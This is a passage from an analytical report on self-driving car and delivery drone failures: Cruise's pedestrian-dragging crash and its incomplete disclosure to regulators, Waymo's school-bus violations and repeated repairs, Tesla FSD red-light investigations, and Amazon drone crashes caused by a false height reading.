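| −0.78 | 30 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | – | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | 31 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | 30 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
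| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

During the pullover, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise's collision detector registered contact when readings from several sensors crossed a threshold. It then estimated the severity and chose a response, based partly on what the car had hit and on which side. The software classed objects as either vulnerable road users or motor vehicles and other large objects. It treated anything it could not classify as a vulnerable road user, so losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference at this stage.

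Her position did affect the car's response. The detector worked out the side of the impact from where the tracking software had placed her just before contact. The tracking depended on lidar, which at such close range could detect only one of her legs, bent up and out towards the next lane. The recorded position was therefore wrong, and the detector registered a collision with the side of the car. The rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but for this side collision they required an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

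The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car to find another. Cruise had programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet (30 metres) in such a search.

This car stopped earlier because the woman's body resisted its movement. One wheel turned at a different rate from the others, so the software entered a degraded state that required a stop. Cruise's engineers told colleagues the next day that the car had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The runtime monitor had misdiagnosed the cause of the wheel-speed difference, but the stop it triggered limited the woman's injuries.

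One of the car's cameras had a better view, showing her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under a car.

### Learned perception and fallback rules

Exponent's published text identifies only path prediction as a component that Cruise had trained on data. The components that detected and classified objects almost certainly included neural networks. The collision detector looks like hand-written code because it had thresholds, fixed categories and prescribed responses, but the redactions make this uncertain.

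The perception software tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. It failed when she was tumbling over the roof of a car and then lying on the road, positions that are rare in training data. It still detected that something was in the lane, so the car braked. It contributed to the dragging by giving the collision detector a poor estimate of her position.

The fallback rules treated this estimate as fact. They allowed the car to drive off 0.05 seconds after stopping, although the software had classified whatever the car had hit as a possible person. In the Tempe crash, Uber's rules had discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever her label changed. Both companies' rules needed steadier perception than their cars had.

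Correcting any one of several errors would probably have prevented the dragging. With an accurate position, the detector would have registered a frontal impact and ordered an emergency stop. With a correct map, the car would have recognised that it was already in a permitted stopping place. Better training and mapping make such errors rarer but cannot rule them out.

Even with the bad position and map, the dragging could have been prevented by a rule such as requiring the car to stay still after contact with anything not known to be a vehicle, until a person confirms that nobody is under or against it. Engineers can check whether the fallback code follows this rule. It works only if the car detects the contact, as Cruise's car did. It would also leave more robotaxis stopped in traffic, and Cruise was already under pressure over stopped cars. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led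 the company to make its cars pull over immediately. The published part of Exponent's report gives only one reason, which is to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

### Whether earlier braking was possible

Exponent attributed the robotaxi's impact with the woman to the Nissan, which had thrown her into the robotaxi's path. It concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also found that the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane was a contributing factor.

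Koopman uses Exponent's figures to argue that the car could have stopped in time. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to recognise the danger instantly. Koopman accepts that readers may find this unrealistic. But the car took about half a second to brake, and both he and Exponent say that braking sooner could have made the impact less severe.

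If the robotaxi had started braking when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have had far more room to stop. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was then about 23 metres from where it later struck her. According to Exponent, braking from such speeds takes 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a distance of 4 to 5 metres. Even if the robotaxi had taken a full second to start braking, it would have stopped within about 13 metres. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Exponent's doubt about whether the collision was avoidable.

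The same figures weaken the comparison with human drivers. Exponent assumed that a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react and just over a second to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available. However, a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking, so adding the times overstates the difficulty. A driver who reacted within about 2.4 seconds could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian. Many drivers would have been slower, and some would not have seen a collision in the next lane as a threat to their own lane.

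Koopman also objects that, before anyone was hurt, the robotaxi accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be clear in time, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. In October 2023, before Exponent's data became public, he had argued on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), for more cautious driving. His claim that the acceleration was inconsistent with California law is weaker, because the provision he cites requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk "or take any other action" needed to keep them safe. The police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations.

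The software needed only a general rule that a collision with a person a few metres away is a reason to slow down. Some of Cruise's staff called the sequence an "insane hypothetical" that no developer could have been expected to handle. They had a point about the exact path the woman took over the Nissan, but the rule did not depend on predicting it. The software's path predictions for her and the Nissan already pointed to a collision, but it did not account for what would happen next. Braking for every near miss in the next lane would quite often be needless, but a collision that has already happened is a much clearer reason to brake.

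Koopman's best-known criticism is that the car in effect forgot the pedestrian. He argues that when a person vanishes from a car's tracking a few metres away, the car should keep a record of her and stay still until it can account for her. Exponent found that the intermittent labels did not contribute to the movement after the crash. It is right that the missing label did not change which response the detector chose, but that is a separate question from whether the car should have moved.

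Exponent and Koopman agree about the dragging itself. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. It also found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore classes the car's weaknesses as functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers the collision detector in 950 driverless systems. (NHTSA lists it as recall 23E-086, filed on 7 November.) Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should stay where it is, for example when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of it. Cruise also said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

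The recall changed only how the cars respond after a collision. It did not require them to slow down for a crash in the next lane, to keep better track of a person thrown from another vehicle, or to recognise legs under the bodywork. Cruise did not disclose whether the update located impacts more accurately or just made the car remain stopped more often.

Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 39 per cent if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, but only 5 per cent if it was one in 100 million, so the crash is some evidence for the higher rate. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" the day after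 it happened and decided with a colleague not to ground the fleet. Yet 950 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would cover about 35 million miles a year. At the estimated rates, they would have between one such collision every three years and three or four a year.

NHTSA had opened a wider investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these ended in a collision and three in an injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA ended the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's closure, and published no finding on whether the cars were cautious enough.

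### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's first press statement, issued about three and a half hours after the crash, did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the employees who wrote it did not yet know about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director, Matthew Wood, told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved again with the woman apparently under it. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this. Senior leaders then decided not to change the press statement. That day, Cruise's press office continued to tell reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

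Later that morning, Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV by video call. It planned to play a 45-second recording that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself", and answer questions. Wood played the recording from his home computer, and his internet connection kept failing. At the NHTSA meeting, he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and did not resume. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in any of these meetings, although notes from a preparatory session show that the company's deputy general counsel considered it the "biggest issue". The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the recording clearly that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

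NHTSA received the full recording a few hours after its meeting. The DMV did not get a copy until 13 October, and its officials say the version they saw at their meeting on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended that meeting remember showing the full version, but one agrees with the DMV, and a search of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

The written record is clearer. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal who said he had not known about the dragging. The one-day report, which a senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve, omitted the dragging, and so did the ten-day report. Cruise included it only in the 30-day report, after GM urged it to and the DMV suspended its permits.

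Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and a fixation on proving that the Nissan had caused the crash. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. It recorded second-hand accounts that a Cruise employee said after the DMV meeting that the company was lucky the officials had not noticed the dragging. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions.

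In November 2024, Cruise went further than its lawyers had and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It did so in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government suspends a criminal charge and drops it if the company meets agreed conditions.

### What the crash cost, and why

The costs had different origins, and some had more than one.

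| Cost | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The collision and dragging |
| Recall of 950 systems | The dragging |
| Suspension of the California driverless permits, October 2023 | The dragging and the disclosure |
| CPUC penalty of $112,500, 2024 | The disclosure |
| NHTSA civil penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | The disclosure |
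| Criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | The disclosure |
| End of GM's robotaxi funding, December 2024 | The time and money needed to expand, and growing competition, according to GM |

When the DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, it said that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise had hindered its assessment of the risk by failing to disclose the pullover. Koopman argues that the poor communication, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. Quinn Emanuel documents anger among DMV officials, which supports his argument. But the safety concern did not depend on what Cruise had said, so if Cruise had given a full account on 3 October, the DMV might have suspended the permits three weeks earlier.

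Two days after the order, Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide. It cited the new estimate of how often such a collision could recur, the DMV's decision and the need to improve public trust. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The dismissals followed from Cruise's handling of the disclosure, while the layoffs followed from a loss of business caused by both the collision and that handling.

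The three government penalties totalled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with Cruise's losses. GM lost roughly $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, just before the crash, which is about $2.1 million every seven or eight hours.

GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise's losses were already very large before the collision, so the whole $10 billion should not be attributed to a software error. The crash and the disclosure made the losses harder to justify, because Cruise spent the following year without a paid driverless service while its main rival, Waymo, expanded. How much GM's decision was due to the earlier losses, and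 how much to the crash and the disclosure, is a matter of judgement.

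## Traffic rules still broken after a repair: school buses and red lights

Cruise had no adequate rule for a car with a person trapped underneath it, but the law sets the rule for a stopped school bus. In Texas, a driver who approaches a bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. Robotaxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, nevertheless drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta, and some did so after Waymo had repaired the software. Waymo knew what the law required, but it had to show that its cars complied and would still comply after the next software update.

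A regression is a fault that a software change introduces into something that worked before. Re-verification means repeating the checks on the changed system, including the parts that engineers did not change, usually by rerunning a stored set of tests. This is especially important for learned components because retraining a network can alter its response to any input, whereas an engineer who edits one line of ordinary code can often work out which functions depend on it.

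### The August 2025 release

Waymo traced the fault to two parts of its software that worked badly together. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A car would stop correctly for a school bus, but the software would then detect that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

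Waymo says this happened only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new method sometimes classified the car as being in the way in cases where the old one apparently had not.

The change in prediction exposed an older weakness in planning. The car had two goals, to stay stopped for a school bus and to avoid blocking it, and the second could override the first. An engineer who tested only the new prediction method might have found it more accurate on average and missed its effect on how the car behaved around school buses.

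Waymo's engineers have published neural networks that predict road users' movements, so this case likely involved a learned component. That is unconfirmed, because the recall report does not specify whether the changed method was learned.

A fairly simple test could have caught the regression. Waymo could replay recordings of school-bus stops through each new release and reject any release in which the car moves off while the stop arm is out. Replay suits this test because a waiting car barely changes the scene, and the test ends as soon as the car moves. In other tests, replay is often unreliable because other road users would have reacted to a car that behaved differently from the one in the recording. Waymo has not published which tests the August release passed.

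### From the first reports to the recall

The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. The first related traffic citation came three days later.

The case became public through a video from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

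Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and identified the fault that month. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and it installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. The correction stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still for a bus. The same release included other improvements around school buses.

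School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing vehicles. By 24 November 2025, the school district had told Waymo of 19 violations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email that NHTSA's Tanya Topka sent the company that day (Topka, 2025). In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

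Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the district said five violations had occurred in November after Waymo issued an update. The district's letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, said the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The complaint about speed is better founded than the complaint that the updates didn't work, because Waymo needed 12 days to update the whole fleet, and some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

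The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo had milder options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding the buses by using their online tracking data.

Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it five days later. Every car already had the new software, so the recall changed none of them. Its legal effect was to put Waymo's account of the defect and the remedy on record and allow NHTSA to judge whether the remedy was adequate.

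That account does not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Some of the others may not have led to a citation, or may have had another cause. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those predate the August release, the cars were already breaking the rule for some other reason. Neither the district nor Waymo has published the dates.

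### The remote assistant's answer

Violations continued in the new year. Austin had documented 23 by late January, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four since the November update. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026.

On the evidence so far, one of the later events had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central divider. A Waymo car with nobody on board, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars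 then overtook the bus.

The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose agents give driverless cars information or advice but do not drive them. Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

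Reuters wrote that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent's answer was wrong, and the car moved off after receiving it. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long they had to look, or why the software needed to ask.

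Even a perfect correction of the August fault would not have prevented this event. The planning software could have obeyed the rule as designed, because it had been told that the bus was not signalling. In a verification claim, the agent's answer belongs to the environment model E. Anyone proving that the car stays still for signalling buses must therefore assume that the agents' answers are right, and that assumption needs its own test. If agents received 500 such questions a week about buses that really were signalling, and answered one in 100 wrongly, five cars a week would pass a bus illegally however good the software was.

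Engineers could reduce the harm from wrong answers by having the car request a second agent's answer before moving, or wait longer. Waiting needlessly behind a parked bus delays traffic for a minute or two, whereas leaving too early risks hitting a child. However, two agents looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake, so a second check would help less than it would if their errors were independent.

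NHTSA had asked about this weakness almost six weeks before the event. In its letter of 3 December, it asked for the criteria that the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

### What Waymo says and what NHTSA reopened

Waymo says none of the school-bus events led to a collision, and no source contradicts this. It also says the sensors and software that detect people kept working while its cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to stop partly because a bus can hide a child who is about to step out.

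The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said he was confident that Waymo's cars behave more safely around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers commit most of the violations in Austin, which once had more than 10,000 a year, but they also make most of the trips. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's violation rate was perhaps ten times the human rate. Checking either claim requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars have met, a number NHTSA also requested in December. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes cannot replace that number, because a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone.

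On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and NHTSA also opened one after the Autopilot recall. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that it would investigate their causes. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

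NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the update, but only about four of Austin's 23 violations up to January did. The agency must therefore know of many incidents that happened later in the school year or that the districts had not made public. This does not show that the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while NHTSA could collect later incidents over nearly a year, during which Waymo also added vehicles. The agency has kept the total confidential, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

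The query may show that the August fault came back, that the correction never fully removed it, or that the later incidents had other causes, as the 12 January incident did. In the last case, Waymo would have repaired the defect it described, but its cars would still have broken the law that made the fault a defect.

### How many clean encounters show that a repair holds

Suppose a car passes a stopped school bus illegally with probability p at each encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, Waymo needs a clean run so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

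(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This is why it takes three million accident-free hours to demonstrate a rate below one accident per million hours.

Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The table uses assumed values of 3,000 encounters a week and 36 weeks in a school year.

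| Rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 school week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 school weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 school weeks, or nearly 3 years |

A single violation raises the number of encounters required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and four raise it to about 9.2/p. Between the November update and late January there were roughly seven school weeks, or 21,000 encounters at the assumed pace. Four violations in that many encounters is a rate of about one in 5,000, but the data would rule out only rates above one in 2,300. Even these figures favor Waymo, because they compare violations reported mainly in one city with encounters across the whole country.

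The same calculation applies to Waymo's statement about citations. From April to early November 2026 there were about 20 school weeks, so perhaps 60,000 encounters. If every violation had produced a citation, having no citations would show that the rate was below one in 20,000, a large improvement on the winter. But many buses have no camera, and Koopman notes that the Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to see a car pass a bus. If only one encounter in ten could have led to a citation, the clean record covers 6,000 encounters and shows only that the rate is below one in 2,000. Waymo's own recordings cover every encounter and would be much better evidence of the rate.

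Assuming that encounters are independent also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A car that misreads one bus's lights will probably misread them again the next morning, so a thousand encounters with the same few buses are weaker evidence than a thousand with different buses.

Software updates are the greatest difficulty for this method because, as Fulton and colleagues pointed out, the evidence for a purely statistical claim has to be collected again after every change. Koopman argues that if the violations were new in the autumn of 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were evidence about different software and had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's recall report says the violations were new. A release used for ten school weeks can accumulate 30,000 encounters at the assumed pace, so driving alone could never demonstrate a violation rate much below one in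 10,000 before the next version replaces it.

Developers can reuse some evidence from an earlier version of the software by showing that a change could not have affected behaviour around school buses, or by replaying old encounters through the new version. With enough recordings, a replay could cover 300,000 encounters in far less than three years. It would test the software's reactions to buses that Waymo's vehicles had already encountered, but not a remote assistant's answers or the software's reactions to buses in a new city.

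### Whether Waymo's other repairs were narrow or general

Over the past three years, Waymo has repeatedly corrected the behaviour behind a group of incidents and later recalled its cars for a related behaviour.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed backwards at an angle | Better prediction of how towed vehicles move |
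| June 2024 | 672 | One car hit a utility pole in an alley | Poles treated as more damaging to hit; hard road edge added to the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past signalling school buses | Staying still takes precedence over clearing the way |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Interim limits on where and when the cars drive |
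| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into motorway roadworks | Better recognition, changed priorities and lower speed |

Waymo's first two repairs dealt only with towed vehicles and poles, but the general requirement was that a car should not drive into solid objects it can see. Meanwhile, Waymo's cars kept hitting gates and chains. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) refers to 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

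The repair for gates and chains covered a broader class of obstacles, and Waymo claimed only that it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of a collision. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while the company was still installing the new software. The report does not give that car's software version, so it is unclear whether the repair failed or had not yet been installed.

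Waymo handled flooding differently. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company excluded more places and weather conditions from its operational design domain that same day. This protects against any error the car might make in a flood, including unanticipated ones, as long as Waymo knows in advance where floods are likely. In May, the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

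Such a restriction can be too narrow, as it was for roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a slip road and entered planned roadworks. Waymo kept its cars off motorways until it had given them better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo again restricted motorway driving, and also changed the software to make the cars better at recognising roadworks and to slow them down when they might be in them. It finished installing the update on 29 June. Slowing down for possible roadworks is a more general repair than relying on a list of closures, although four months is too short a time to judge it.

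Waymo gives partly similar reasons for the school-bus and roadworks failures. The car could put too much weight on clearing the way rather than waiting for a bus, or on avoiding other hazards rather than staying out of a closed lane. Engineers can write down which of two goals takes precedence and check that the planner follows that order for every possible combination of inputs, without defining what a school bus looks like. This check is much harder if the planner is a trained network that weighs all its goals together, because the order of precedence is then not written anywhere.

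### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

On 9 October 2025, NHTSA announced an investigation of an estimated 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports that they had run red lights and moved into oncoming lanes. The Xinhua article reprinted in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle, and four of those six caused injuries. Other owners complained that the system misread traffic lights or did not stop completely. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings.

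FSD is a learned system, so this is a confirmed case, but nobody outside Tesla can say which part failed. A car may run a red light because it failed to detect the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly but its planner sent the car through anyway. The number of reports doesn't show how often this happens, because these cars pass an enormous number of traffic lights and many violations go unreported.

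Unlike a Waymo car, a Tesla using FSD has a driver who is supposed to catch such errors, but at a red light that driver has very little time. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², so an attentive driver has no reason for alarm until the car is that close to the line. If it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it needs 14 metres. The driver therefore has 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing down and start braking hard. With the 1.5-second reaction time from the simulator study, the car would stop about two metres past the line. Stopping there would often avoid a crash, but a driver who had just looked away would stop about nine metres past the line, probably in the path of crossing traffic.

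Tesla released updated software the week NHTSA announced the investigation. As with Waymo, reports about one version give the agency little information about the next. As of November 2026, NHTSA is not known to have published a conclusion. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes an upgrade to an engineering analysis, but that upgrade is part of the separate investigation into poor visibility.

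Similar allegations have continued. A Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, aged 82. Tesla's data show that its driver assistance was on, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026), though the headline does not specify whether this was FSD or Autopilot. In October 2026, NHTSA was also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

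## Sensor errors and missing backups in drones

A software update also preceded the crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in December 2024. Rerunning old tests on the new version might have caught the fault, but that does not explain why one wrong height reading could bring down an aircraft. Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its failure alone makes the whole system fail. An undamaged sensor can have the same effect if it reports a false value and the machine has no other way to check it.

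### How a false reading becomes a fatal command

Suppose a drone's landing code switches off the motors once the measured height has stayed below 10 centimetres for half a second. The rule is sensible because spinning propellers can injure anyone who approaches a drone on the ground. A reviewer could prove that the code never stops the motors above 10 centimetres, provided that the measured height is correct. That assumption belongs to the environment model E in a verification claim. If the sensor reports 5 centimetres for half a second while the drone hovers at 60 metres, the code switches off the motors as designed and the drone falls.

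A car that loses power slows down, and a stop at the kerb is usually a tolerable minimal risk condition. A hovering drone stays up only while its motors run, so switching everything off is the worst response. It also cannot hover for long, because hovering drains the battery. It has to land, which requires working motors, a fairly accurate height reading and a clear patch of ground. An emergency landing therefore depends on much of the equipment whose failure would make it necessary.

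The usual protection is redundancy, or having more than one source for the same information. With three sensors, the software can require at least two to agree before it acts. This works well only if the sensors rarely make the same mistake at the same time. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that Amazon hopes to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. The table applies an invented error rate to that number of flights, with each sensor falsely reporting a touchdown on one flight in 10,000.

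| Arrangement | False touchdowns | In 500 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Two of three must agree, errors independent | 1 in 33 million | 15 |
| Two of three must agree, 5 per cent of errors affect all three | 1 in 200,000 | 2,500 |

Backup sensors lose most of their benefit if a small share of errors affects all of them at once. Three identical sensors under the same drone would probably share many errors, since rain or dust that causes a false reading in one is likely to do the same in the others. A sensor that works on a different physical principle is a better backup.

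### The crashes at Amazon's test range

Amazon's MK30 drone has six propellers, takes off vertically and then cruises on wings at about 67 mph (108 km/h). It drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres), so it normally lands only at Amazon's sites.

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, describes the crashes in detail. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone was returning to its landing pad at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon, after dropping a package at a mock house. Its software switched off the motors while it was still 217 feet (66 metres) up. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to a second MK30 at 183 feet (56 metres). Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 66 metres hits the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 130 km/h.

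The NTSB gave the probable cause of the first crash as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power in flight, according to the record copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The agency also told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", DroneDJ (2025) reported.

The rest of the explanation has weaker support. Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents that attributed the wrong height to lidar and said the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. According to DroneDJ, the update had increased their sensitivity. That would make physical sense, because a more sensitive receiver picks up fainter reflections, including those from raindrops. A lidar pulse takes about 440 nanoseconds to return from the ground 66 metres below, but less than one nanosecond to return from a raindrop 10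 centimetres away.

But FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The two accounts may be compatible. For a later crash at the same range, the NTSB took the weather from an observation made at the nearby airport 20 minutes after the crash. If it did the same for the December crash, it could have missed a light shower. Either way, the probable cause depends on the false height and the update, not on the rain.

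### The missing landing switches

The NTSB did not mention a missing backup in its probable cause. Three people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously said that Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a backup that the MK30 lacked. The backup was a pair of squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of these people said that the MK27 accepted a landing as complete only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed.

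Under that rule, the switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading in mid-air by two to one, and the motors would have kept running. The drone would have fallen only if one of the switches had also failed. Ice or mud can jam a switch, but a shower that confuses a lidar is unlikely to press one in, so the switches were a backup that shared few errors with the main sensor.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. She did not dispute that the sensors had been removed. Her objection is fair up to a point, because nobody has tested an MK30 with switches under the same conditions, and the MK27 may have had other weaknesses.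 A plausible reason for the change is that Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, where confirming contact with the ground matters more.

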